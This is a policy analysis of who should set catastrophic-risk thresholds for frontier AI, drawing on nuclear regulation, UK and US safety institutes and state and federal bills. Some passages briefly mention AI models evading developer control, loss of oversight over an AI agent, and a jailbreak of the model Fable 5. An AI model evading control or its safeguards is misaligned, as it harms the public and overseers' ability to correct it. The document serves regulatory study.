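5. Ideally, then, regulators should set the limit. Until they do, companies should set one themselves, because even an imperfect explicit limit is better than none.

Nuclear history supports the third step. In 1981 Chauncey Starr of the Electric Power Research Institute, the electricity industry's research body, argued that utilities already had a strong financial reason to prevent accidents, since an accident could destroy an expensive plant. Yet even he accepted that the NRC had to set the criteria for features that protect the public but not the plant, such as containment buildings and remote sites. AI developers similarly have a commercial reason to stop their models from deleting customers' files, but a filter that blocks advice on making weapons mainly protects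 the public.

There is also some evidence for the fourth step. In 1981 the Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade body, proposed its own safety goals, including the same limit on serious core damage that the NRC proposed the following year, one in 10,000 per year. But the Forum would have justified spending only a tenth as much to protect the public. When deciding whether a safety improvement was worth its cost, it would have counted $100 for each unit of radiation dose spared the population, while the NRC's draft counted $1,000. The Forum's defence was that its figure amounted to about $1 million per life saved, comparable to the typical figure for other health and safety measures.

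A regulator's incentives may be better than a company's and still be flawed. Congress created the NRC in 1974 by splitting up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power. A government that sees AI as a race against other countries has a similar conflict, whichever agency does the regulating. Koessler and colleagues themselves list geopolitics among the considerations for regulators deciding which harms a threshold should cover.

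The argument from legitimacy is also weaker when harm can cross borders. The NRC's numbers cover people who live within ten miles of an American reactor, and most of them can vote for the Congress that oversees the agency. Koessler and colleagues say that an AI threshold may need to cover harm anywhere in the world. If a US regulator set it, people in Brazil or Kenya would live with a limit chosen by officials they had no say in appointing. They would arguably be better off than if a company in California had chosen it, but because the argument compares regulators only with companies, it does not show that one country's regulator is legitimate enough to set a limit for people elsewhere.

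### What the regulator would have to check

A regulator that sets a risk threshold does not have to prescribe particular safeguards. Companies can look for the cheapest way to meet the limit, which helps when the technology changes quickly. But Koessler and colleagues warn that checking compliance takes a lot of effort and expertise, because someone has to examine each company's risk estimate. The regulator can require a safety case that sets out the company's reasoning, but it may also have to make its own estimate, since companies have a reason to produce low ones.

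Risk estimates for nuclear plants can be unreliable. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), a group that campaigns on nuclear safety, compared two Tennessee plants, Sequoyah and Watts Bar, that have the same design and owner. The original calculations made an accident at Watts Bar about 13 times as likely as one at Sequoyah. After some recalculation, the ratio fell to two. Differences between the sites might explain some of the original gap, but most of it probably came from the analysts' assumptions. The group also points to a backup shutdown system in plants designed by General Electric that has proved much less reliable in practice than estimated in the risk assessments. The group is a critic of the industry and chose examples that suit its case. Even so, these estimates were for machines that engineers had studied for decades, and AI developers have far less evidence to work with.

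A company can also leave out information its regulator needs. Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed more than 300 people. In both, an automated flight-control feature acted on faulty sensor data and forced the aircraft into a dive. Boeing had not given regulators or pilots critical information about the feature's risks. The one-in-a-billion standard was in force throughout. Behrens and Özcan conclude that standards are not enough without oversight, and note that the US tightened its licensing process afterwards. The crashes also show how much an agency's verdict can depend on what the manufacturer tells it, even with a mature regulator and a precise limit.

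To make its own estimates, an AI regulator would need both the government's intelligence about attackers and the companies' knowledge of their models. A regulator with the legal power to demand test results and access to models could combine the two, perhaps with help from a state testing body such as the UK AI Security Institute. Without that power, it would have to rely on the companies for much of each estimate.

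### How far the analogy goes

Behrens and Özcan chose their four industries partly because these already had well-developed risk management systems. They were therefore likely to find government agencies in charge, and the comparison cannot show that public limits made those industries safe. They also acknowledge that the rules often came late. The US introduced safety procedures for federally owned dams in 1978, after several failures, including the Teton Dam's in 1976. They want governments to act on AI before a comparable disaster.

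Nuclear regulators chose how much risk to tolerate before they had a record of catastrophes. According to the OECD's account of the expert session during the Paris summit, some participants noted that nuclear power was also new when people first discussed thresholds for it. They were replying to the common objection that reactors and aircraft have long safety records and advanced AI does not. F. R. Farmer, a British engineer, proposed a numerical limit for reactor accidents in 1967, eight years before the first full risk study. When the NRC adopted its policy in 1986, it acknowledged that many of the uncertainties came from a lack of experience with severe accidents.

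Reactor analysts could study how often pumps and valves fail and calculate how those failures might combine. The NRC had no basis for measuring the risks of sabotage or theft of nuclear material, so it left them out of its 1983 policy and promised to keep them very low by other means. The nuclear precedent for numerical limits therefore covers accidents but not deliberate misuse, which accounts for many of the AI dangers that worry governments and dominates many AI frameworks. The closer nuclear precedent for misuse is physical security, where the NRC set no numerical safety goal.

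The second objection is that an AI model has no single use. Koessler and colleagues answer part of it. A regulator could limit the threshold to certain harms, just as courts often have to decide which of an action's many effects someone is responsible for. They suggest focusing on single events that cause large-scale harm, where no company further down the chain could be held accountable.

A regulator needs some idea of the benefits as well as the harms to decide how much risk is worth accepting. Nuclear regulators could use coal plants as a comparison. The NRC's advisory committee cited an estimate that pollution from a coal plant generating 10 billion kilowatt-hours would kill between 10 and 200 people. The committee proposed that a nuclear plant producing the same electricity should cause no more than 10 delayed cancer deaths, with a goal of fewer than two. No other technology provides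 everything a general-purpose AI model does, so AI regulators have no similar comparison.

Shipping regulators have instead worked out how much benefit aviation provides for each death it risks, using company revenue to measure the benefit, and applied that ratio to ships. Koessler and colleagues point out that revenue would miss many of AI's possible benefits, such as scientific discoveries.

Most regulators copy limits from other industries or countries, which could go badly wrong for AI. The Dutch nuclear regulator, for example, tolerates an accident that kills 10 people once in 100,000 years, but one that kills 100 people only once in 10 million years. Each tenfold increase in deaths makes the limit a hundred times stricter. If a regulator applied the same formula to an AI-assisted pandemic that killed a million people, the tolerated chance would be one in a million billion per year.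 No available evidence could show that a model met that limit. A limit for AI catastrophes would have to be plausibly testable, even if that made it look lax beside the nuclear figures.

Regulators in Denmark and Japan judge each medicine individually instead of applying one numerical risk limit to all of them. They weigh its benefits against its risks using clinical trials, and can revise their judgment as they collect more evidence after it goes on sale. Weighing benefits and risks before sale suits a product with a stated use better than a general-purpose AI model. Continued monitoring would be easier to apply to AI. Behrens and Özcan found that the company frameworks they reviewed covered only a model's initial release, although some developers have since gone further, including Anthropic with its regular risk reports.

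The nuclear precedent is discouraging for anyone who wants a binding numerical limit soon. The NRC adopted its final policy 19 years after Farmer's proposal, whereas AI developers release new models every few months. But nuclear regulators required cautious reactor designs, containment and sites away from large populations long before they could say how much risk remained. An AI regulator could similarly require specific tests and safeguards now. It could also try out numerical goals alongside them, as the NRC did from 1983, before deciding how much weight to give the numbers.

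## The Berkeley proposal and national AI safety institutes

In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, published in February 2025, Deepika Raman and four colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity proposed a division of labour for AI that resembles nuclear regulation. Government testing bodies would be among those judging developers' claims. Raman and one of those colleagues, Jessica Newman, later helped write the article that called Google's sole control over its cyberattack threshold "chilling".

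### Who does what in the Berkeley proposal

Governments decide how severe each kind of harm is and how much of it society will accept. They also supply a list of risk categories that safety frameworks can share. Developers carry the burden of proof, and each must show in a safety case that its model stays within the limits. Safety institutes and sector regulators must develop enough expertise to judge those safety cases.

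Responsibility for estimating risk is also split. The company that built the model has to estimate the risk of a single catastrophic event, such as a biological attack, and cannot pass that job to the businesses that use the model. Researchers and civil society groups assess the severity of harms that build up slowly, such as widespread discrimination.

Raman and colleagues oppose letting industry set the tolerated level of risk, mainly because tolerance for risk differs between sectors, types of institution and countries. A rich country might be able to withstand damage to its infrastructure that would be a catastrophe in a poorer one. A system that works worse for one group of people may cause deep resentment in a place with a history of mistreating that group. They also think self-regulation has proved inadequate, and cite a survey in which most experts wanted third parties to set thresholds.

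Differing risk tolerance is a good argument against letting one company choose for everybody, but it counts just as much against letting one government choose. Firms in the United States and China develop most frontier models. The proposal mentions international agreements only as a way to standardise risk categories, so it doesn't explain whose tolerance applies to a model used in 100 countries.

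Within each country, Raman and colleagues call for deliberation among many stakeholders, including experts in fields such as national security, environmental science and human rights. They also want developers and governments to involve vulnerable communities early. The first draft of their proposal, in November 2024, covered only capabilities that criminals or hostile states could misuse. A workshop the next month, with participants from universities, companies, civil society and government, greatly influenced the revision. The final version also covers discrimination, socioeconomic disruption and other harms that can occur without an attacker. The choice of participants can therefore affect which harms count as intolerable, as well as how much of each to accept.

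### What the proposal leaves open

The recommended thresholds are cautious. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a model reaches the threshold if it is "substantially more useful" to a malicious user than existing sources such as the internet and technical manuals. Raman and colleagues define "substantial" loosely, as more than merely detectable. For cyberattacks, a model reaches the threshold if it can help people create new or highly sophisticated attacks. OpenAI's Critical level requires a model to do such things with little or no human help, so a model would normally reach the Berkeley threshold first.

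The Berkeley proposal also recommends applying some thresholds as if models had no safeguards, because users can often get around them. For models whose weights anyone can download, it suggests setting the limit perhaps halfway to the level of a human expert.

But Raman and colleagues say that they do not draw red lines for intolerable outcomes, and they offer their work as a template for others. Some of their sample thresholds have letters in place of numbers, so whoever fills in the numbers sets the threshold. One of these would apply when misuse of a model raises the reach of misinformation by "x%" and engagement with it passes "y%".

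The Berkeley proposal also lets developers choose which point in a range of results counts. A developer that measures how much a model helps novices can compare the threshold with either the average result or the upper end of the margin of error. If the margin of error includes the threshold, Raman and colleagues sensibly advise running a larger trial, but that takes time, and the new margin may still include the threshold.

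Under the Berkeley proposal, governments "establish" the limits and stakeholders deliberate, but the proposal does not specify whether the deliberation binds the government, or whether a legislature, a minister or an agency makes the final choice. It also does not specify who would stop a release if a safety institute rejected a developer's safety case. The answer depends partly on what safety institutes can do.

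### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK government founded its institute in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, told the chair of a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and fraud. His examples did not include discrimination, which the Berkeley group had just added to its list of intolerable risks.

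The institute, known as AISI, has no power to stop a model. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November, the Members of Parliament on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praised its expertise but wrote that it "is not a regulator" and relies on voluntary cooperation. Companies do not have to show it new models before release or tell it about incidents. If AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe, the company does not have to act. The committee listed ten gaps in the UK's arrangements, and the first was that nobody has defined acceptable harms and risk thresholds.

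AISI tests models but does not set risk thresholds. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes its findings as evidence that informs policy and helps companies make deployment decisions. Earlier UK government guidance, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, included specifying risk thresholds in advance among the practices it set out for companies.

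Voluntary access can lapse. In October 2026, ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reported that AISI could once again see major US models before release, which implies that it had lost access for a time.

AISI's funding is more secure. In October the British government promised it an additional £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

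Its legal position may also change, though accounts differ on how much. The government first said it would consider stronger protections, and Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a technology and society research body, objected that this created no new regulatory powers or obligations on developers. On 19 October ministers tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads it as giving the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, make them run tests and punish refusal. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a narrower power to learn how AI-related security incidents happen so that the government can prevent them from recurring, with details to follow in later legislation. Miller, in *Cyber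 security*, says the clause lets the government gather information after an incident in which people lost oversight or control of an AI agent, though when an MP asked for an example, the minister said he might have to write to her.

Smith was campaigning against the clause, so the narrower accounts are probably closer to how ministers would use it. If so, the government could investigate after something had gone wrong, but it would gain no general right to test a model before release and no threshold to test it against.

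### The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The American institute, CAISI, is part of the Commerce Department. In autumn 2026 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It evaluates models that developers submit voluntarily and has a role in the administration's framework for testing models before deployment. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the institute had no statute of its own in June, when the House science committee advanced a bill to establish it in law and authorise its funding.

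The US center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of Britain's AISI, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). That implies roughly $80 million for AISI.

CAISI's leadership has been unstable. One director lasted only days in April 2026. The next, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*), and the head of CAISI's parent agency has run it since. CAISI also stopped publishing reports on how safely particular systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

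In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and answer to the president's science and cybersecurity officials. A White House official said the move was necessary because of poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Some people who follow CAISI think being closer to the president could bring it influence and money. Others fear the White House could alter or suppress its findings to please the industry, which outsiders would find hard to detect because CAISI no longer publishes its results.

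### Third Way's case for mandatory vetting

In August 2026, Third Way, a centre-left think tank in Washington, published the most direct argument for expanding CAISI's role. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, argues that the United States should check every frontier model before release, as it does cars, medicines and nuclear technology, and block the release of any model that fails. He says CAISI cannot do this now because developers can leave its voluntary review at any time and its budget, which he puts at $15 million, is too small to assess models reliably and systematically. He wants Congress to give it at least $100 million a year.

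The memo does not estimate what it costs to evaluate one model or how many models CAISI would have to cover, so the $100 million figure is hard to check. It is close to what AISI appears to spend, which supports it somewhat, and the America First Policy Institute, a right-leaning think tank, proposed the same sum. But AISI lost access to American models despite its larger budget, so more money would not solve Sexton's first problem, which requires a law.

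Sexton's main evidence against the present system is what happened to Anthropic's model Fable 5. On 12 June 2026 the US government issued an export control order that effectively suspended access to the model worldwide. Another company had found a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, and alerted officials who had played no part in earlier safety evaluations. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining why or saying what had changed.

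Sexton suspects favouritism because Anthropic had fallen out with the Department of War and the government took no such action against OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which he says has similar capabilities. This part of his case is weak, because his source for the similarity compares the two models at coding, which is little evidence of whether their safeguards were equally easy to defeat. His broader complaint does not depend on favouritism. The US government already has the power to take a model off the market, and it used that power without a published threshold or a systematic evaluation.

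Sexton wants an evaluation that answers the question "Is this model safe to release?" He would have the agency consult the intelligence services, give defenders of critical infrastructure early access, keep testing after release, and make any block on a model temporary and reversible where possible. He does not say how much risk would make a model unsafe. If Congress passed such a law without setting a limit, CAISI's staff would have to choose one themselves. Congress put nuclear regulators in the same position in 1954, and the NRC adopted numerical goals only 32 years later.

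Sexton acknowledges drawbacks to putting CAISI in charge. Government agencies can take years to reach decisions, while developers release models every few months. An agency inside the executive branch is also exposed to the kind of White House interference he criticises in the Fable 5 case. His alternative is for the government to license private verifiers, though he thinks this would also require a properly funded CAISI.

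### Whether institutes should set thresholds or only test

One argument for letting an institute set thresholds is that it can have more information. An institute that tests models from several companies can compare them, which no single developer can do, and it could estimate their combined risk. That would help with the "boiling frog" problem, where each release looks acceptable compared with the last. A government body can also use classified information more easily than a private one, and Sexton thinks such information could materially change the verdict on a model.

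The institute cannot determine from that knowledge alone how much added risk people should accept. The Commons committee proposes that ministers, accountable to Parliament, decide which risks society should accept, that AISI provide the technical evidence, and that a new regulator, separate from AISI, enforce the ministers' decisions. The regulator could require independent verification, pause risky training, and delay or prohibit a release. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* summarises the committee's view that the public is entitled to know who sets the limits, what evidence they use, how to challenge the limits and who acts on a breach.

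| Task | Raman and colleagues | Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee | Sexton, if CAISI does the vetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the tolerated level | Governments, with stakeholder deliberation | Ministers accountable to Parliament | CAISI, by default |
| Make it measurable | Developers or regulators | AISI supplies the technical evidence | CAISI, through standard procedures |
| Check | Safety institutes and sector regulators judge developers' safety cases | Independent evaluators | CAISI |
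| Act on a breach | Left open | A new regulator | CAISI |

The lack of a democratic mandate is a serious objection to an institute that acts on its own authority, but a legislature could answer much of that objection. The NRC's commissioners are also unelected, but they set their safety goals under powers that Congress gave them, after publishing a draft for comment. Parliament or Congress could ask an institute to propose a limit, require it to consult the public, and keep the power to overrule it, though neither has done so.

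Another worry is that an institute with regulatory power would lose the trust it needs to test models. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* recommends that AISI become an independent technical body at arm's length from ministers, and argues that turning it into a regulator would threaten its standing. ControlAI, which campaigns for regulation of advanced AI, would instead make AISI the regulator, with authority to enforce safety standards on models above certain levels of computing power and general ability. It notes that the government had already promised to put AISI on a statutory footing.

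The argument from trust is strongest while access is voluntary, because a company that expects AISI's tests to block its product can decline to submit it. Once the law guarantees access, the company can't refuse, although its engineers might still become more guarded about early results and doubts. Separating the regulator from AISI would help only partly. If the regulator acted mainly on AISI's findings, developers would know that a bad result could still stop a release. But separation would free AISI's scientists from pressure to adjust their results to justify an earlier decision to approve or block a model.

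Changes of government threaten an institute whether it sets thresholds or only tests models. As the British and American cases show, governments can rename an institute, narrow its subject or move its staff. Testing is of little use to the public if the institute stops publishing, so this risk is a reason to give institutes a legal duty to publish and leaders whom politicians cannot easily remove. It is a weaker reason to stop institutes from setting thresholds, because the ministers who might set them instead also change.

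A British threshold would also have limited reach. Smith points out that the UK has no developer of general-purpose models and depends on American and Chinese ones. She cites GovAI research finding that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the United States, and 11% in the European Union. A strict British threshold might add to those delays without stopping a model from being used elsewhere, and an attack made with that model could still reach Britain. That is one reason UK ministers want other countries to agree on common rules, and why safety institutes have tried to work as a network.

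AISI may come close to setting thresholds by that route. On 1 December 2026, 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* announced that the institute would publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting. In the same statement, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that elected governments should shape the future of AI. These two positions are compatible if the standards cover how to test a model and report the results. The Tony Blair Institute, however, counts thresholds among the technical details of AI regulation. A standard that specified how much help with a pathogen is too much would contain the judgement that the Commons committee reserves for ministers. If ministers adopted that standard as a technical matter, AISI would in practice have made the judgement for them.

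## What United States legislatures fix and what they leave to developers

Lawmakers can decide by statute what risk is intolerable instead of leaving that judgement to technical experts, and American legislatures have partly done so. Since 2025 they have defined how many deaths, or how much damage, makes a catastrophe. They have mostly left developers to decide what probability of catastrophe is acceptable and which test results would be warning signs.

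### State laws and the size of the harm

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

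The legislature defined how severe a harm must be and which kinds of danger count. The law describes probability only as "foreseeable and material", and it contains no test that a model can pass or fail. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a safety framework that describes their own thresholds. They must explain how they use third parties to assess risk, but they do not have to hire an auditor. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

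Fixing the severity still matters because a company cannot satisfy the law by reserving the word "catastrophic" for larger harms. OpenAI's framework concerns harms that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars. A model that could help someone kill 200 people falls below that level but well within California's definition. The single-incident rule, however, narrows the law's reach. If a model ran 10,000 separate frauds that cost $500,000 each, the losses would come to $5 billion, but a court might still find that they did not meet the legal definition of a catastrophe.

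New York's legislature first tried to go further than California's. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as passed in June 2025, barred developers from releasing a model that would create an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion in damage. The ban set a limit on tolerable risk, although courts would have had to decide what "unreasonable" meant. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with lawmakers to bring it closer to California's law. The amended version, which takes effect in January 2027, dropped the ban.

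The amended penalty clause appears in a later bill, the New York Senate's *S. 10373* (2026). A developer can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation, and up to $3 million for later ones, if it fails to publish a required document, makes a prohibited statement, does not report an incident or breaks its own framework. The clause does not penalize releasing a model that is too dangerous, so a developer can follow a lax framework without being fined for it.

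S. 10373, which Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced in May 2026, would add a yearly outside check. Until 2029, developers could choose any verifier without a financial stake in them. From then on, they would have to use one accredited by a state office. The verifier would report whether the developer had followed its framework, where the framework was too vague to check, and whether the developer's public statements matched the findings. The verifier would not have to judge whether the thresholds were strict enough.

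Illinois lawmakers passed their own frontier law, SB 315, in May 2026. It requires annual independent audits from 2028. OpenAI wants Congress to copy the three state laws, which it says share common requirements. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique for the Institute for Security and Technology, is less sure that they fit together. Khan points out that the state laws, voluntary commitments and European rules OpenAI wants to build on use different definitions, thresholds and reporting formats.

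California lawmakers also considered who may check AI systems, in two bills carried over from 2025 into 2026. As first drafted, SB 813 would have had the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and each body would have proposed its own way of keeping risk acceptable. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state before carrying out audits required by state law, and would have set rules for their conduct. Neither draft set a numerical limit on acceptable risk.

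### The FRONTIER Act's test of acceptable risk

The U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) comes closer to fixing a tolerated level. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. It keeps California's figures of 50 people and $1 billion, and covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It widens the weapons clause to include cyber weapons and to count any assistance that is not publicly available, whether or not it is expert-level.

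The new element is a definition of "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". A developer reaches them when the expected benefits of its model outweigh the catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. Unlike the state laws, this definition limits how much risk is acceptable, but the limit rises with the model's expected benefits.

Suppose a model is expected to bring $300 billion in benefits and the feared catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. If the regulator only compares the benefits with the catastrophe's probability times its cost, the model passes as long as the chance of catastrophe is below 3%. If the expected benefits double, that limit rises to 6%. A fixed limit, like those nuclear regulators use, would stay the same.

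The benefits are also the easier side to inflate. The bill doesn't specify whose benefits count, so a developer could try to include its own profits. It also gives no baseline. If a rival already sells a model that is nearly as good, a strict reading would count only what the new model adds, which is much less than its total value. Comparing totals also hides that the people who gain from a model may live in different countries from the people an engineered pathogen would kill. The NRC also weighs costs against benefits, but it has safety goals as well, and the FRONTIER Act has no equivalent to them.

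Congress would not turn the test into anything measurable. The bill spreads that work across three parties:

- The developer identifies its own risk thresholds, as under California's law.
- A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security issues minimum requirements for safety frameworks within 180 days of enactment and reviews them every year. These have to address how developers identify their thresholds. The Under Secretary could arguably use them to impose a minimum threshold, but does not have to.
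- An independent verification organisation, a private body that the Under Secretary licenses, proposes the benchmarks and methods it will use to judge whether a developer's risk is acceptable. The Under Secretary must find the whole plan adequate before granting a licence, and can take advice from expert panels.

The verifier's plan probably matters most, because it is where someone finally has to say which test results are compatible with benefits that outweigh the risk. Two licensed verifiers could give different answers about the same model, and the bill does not require either to state what probability of catastrophe it treated as acceptable.

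### Who checks, and what happens after a failure

The checks depend on the developer's size. A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. It must hire a third party every year to audit whether it followed its own framework. The auditor needs no licence, but the auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee cannot depend on the result.

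A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, must also retain a licensed verifier. The verifier is the only checker required to assess whether the framework itself is good enough. It must report at least every six months, and its work includes models that the company uses only internally. To get a licence, a verifier must show that it is independent of the AI industry. It can lose the licence if models it verified have inadequate protection, unless it flagged the problem and the developer ignored its advice. In return, it is immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, with an exception for wilful misconduct.

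If the verifier finds the protections inadequate, it recommends corrections. The developer has 14 days to tell the verifier what it has done or plans to do, and the verifier has another seven to say whether that is enough. Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the developer must send the Under Secretary a summary of the findings that includes the verifier's opinion. A developer that skips these steps can be fined up to $1 million a day. But the bill does not make it an offence to keep selling a model whose protections the verifier considers inadequate. The Under Secretary's rules must include provisions on when corrective action is mandatory, and these could either close this gap or leave it open.

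The Secretary of Commerce may suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A verifier that finds such a risk in an inadequately protected model must alert the Secretary within 72 hours. The first order lasts up to 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it by making a fresh finding each time. Violations carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully violates an order can go to prison for up to ten years.

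The bill leaves unclear what counts as imminent. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", and a catastrophic risk as only a foreseeable and material chance of disaster. Under a literal reading, a model could carry a present catastrophic risk even though its benefits outweigh that risk, so the Secretary could suspend a model that had passed its verifier's test. Under the ordinary meaning of "imminent", the Secretary could suspend models only in the worst cases, and a model could fail the test and stay on sale. The Secretary would choose between these readings first. Courts could later overturn a final order as arbitrary or unlawful, but before then they could review the provisional order only on constitutional claims.

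The emergency clause does constrain the government in one respect, since it would be the only lawful way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Final orders would have to give written reasons and the conditions for lifting them, and the Secretary would have to publish them, with redactions. If the bill had been law in June, and a court had accepted that catastrophic risk was the reason for the export control order against Anthropic's Fable 5, that order would have been unenforceable.

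| Task | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | FRONTIER Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the tolerated level | Law fixes the size of harm, developer decides the rest | Law fixes the size of harm, developer decides the rest | Bill fixes the size of harm and requires benefits to outweigh risk |
| Make it measurable | Developer | Developer | Developer and licensed verifier, under federal rules |
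| Check | Developer | Developer, with a yearly outside verifier if S. 10373 passes | Hired auditor, plus a licensed verifier for the largest developers |
| Act on a breach | Attorney general can seek fines | Attorney general can seek fines | Attorneys general can seek fines and injunctions, Commerce Secretary can suspend a model |

Under all three, the clearest offence is for a developer to break its own framework. That makes company promises enforceable, which the Seoul commitments did not, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. The FRONTIER Act lets a developer make a major change to its framework and publish the justification up to 30 days later. Anthropic's rewording of its research threshold in 2026 would probably have complied. A licensed verifier could object that the new wording was too weak, but a developer below the "very large" tier would not have one.

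### Where the bill stands

The FRONTIER Act, a July bill, grew out of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June. The draft would have required incident reports to go to CAISI within 15 days (Rep. Trahan's office, *GAAIA discussion draft section by section*), while the FRONTIER Act would require them to go to the Under Secretary within 72 hours. The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December.

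The November elections gave Democrats at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. They also relay a Politico report that Trahan is reworking the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. Her version would add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress meets in January must start again. Democrats will then be four votes short of the 60 that most Senate legislation needs, and a Republican president can veto it, so they will need Republican support.

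The main dispute has been over state laws. The June draft would have blocked certain state rules for three years. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, complained in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". The July bill would block state rules on fewer subjects, but with no end date. States could not impose new obligations on developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. The bill does not list setting a tolerated level of risk, so a state could arguably still ban models above a certain level, but it couldn't require the disclosures or outside checks that would reveal whether a model had reached it.

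The bill's timing is also a problem, because its limits on the states would take effect on enactment, while developers would have a year to publish their frameworks and licensed assessments would become compulsory only a year after the first suitable verifier got its licence. If the Under Secretary used the full 180 days to write the rules, assessments would become compulsory about 18 months after enactment at the earliest. If no verifier qualified for a licence, they would never become compulsory. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, in a statement carried by Capitol Releases, called the bill the strongest federal proposal so far but asked Congress to keep state laws in place until their replacements are ready. Khan had raised the same problem with OpenAI's plan.

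Trahan has since moved towards the critics. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), she published an outline on 19 November under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive, but she had not released the full text by the end of the month. If a state set a lower capability threshold than the federal rules but required no audit, someone would have to decide whether its law was more protective overall.

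### The argument for elected lawmakers

Democracies usually settle value judgements for everyone by a vote of elected representatives. Voters can remove legislators who choose badly, but they cannot remove Anthropic's Board and can only indirectly remove the head of a safety institute. OpenAI makes much the same case in its June blueprint for federal law, which Khan reproduces, arguing that society should decide how to manage these risks "through representative government, not by private companies acting alone".

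Companies also have less freedom to ignore a law than a voluntary commitment. Signatories of the Seoul commitments that published no framework faced no penalty, but a large developer that published nothing under California's law could be fined. A law also applies equally to careful and careless developers. Among the companies it covers, that would answer Anthropic's worry that a developer that pauses alone hands the lead to others.

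Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's outlook, cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. But the question combined AI with data centres, which many people oppose because of electricity bills, so the result is weak evidence of how much catastrophic risk the public would accept. Elections give legislators the authority to choose a limit, but they don't show which limit voters want.

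American legislatures have so far used little of this authority. The argument for having elected officials set thresholds is about how much risk to tolerate, and the state laws leave most of that decision to developers. The omission can be deliberate, as when New York's legislature wrote a limit into the RAISE Act and then gave it up.

### Objections, and the case for delegating the measure

Congress has been slow to set frontier rules. It has been debating them while OpenAI took 27 days to go from suspecting that Astra was Critical to releasing it. Saxena reports that Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow". Defining terms can take even longer. Khan notes that a 2022 federal law on reporting cyber incidents still had no settled definition of the incidents it covers four years after Congress passed it. States have been faster, with three frontier laws in about a year. In *Panelists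 Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Keith (2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, defends states as laboratories for Congress to learn from and said of the proposed three-year block, "Three years is a lifetime in AI".

Lawmakers also lack technical knowledge, and their definitions can miss the case they have in mind. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of dangerous systems. The bill covers only systems offered to outside customers and excludes incidents during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the break-in began during a test of a model OpenAI had not released. The FRONTIER Act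 avoids this mistake by covering development and internal use.

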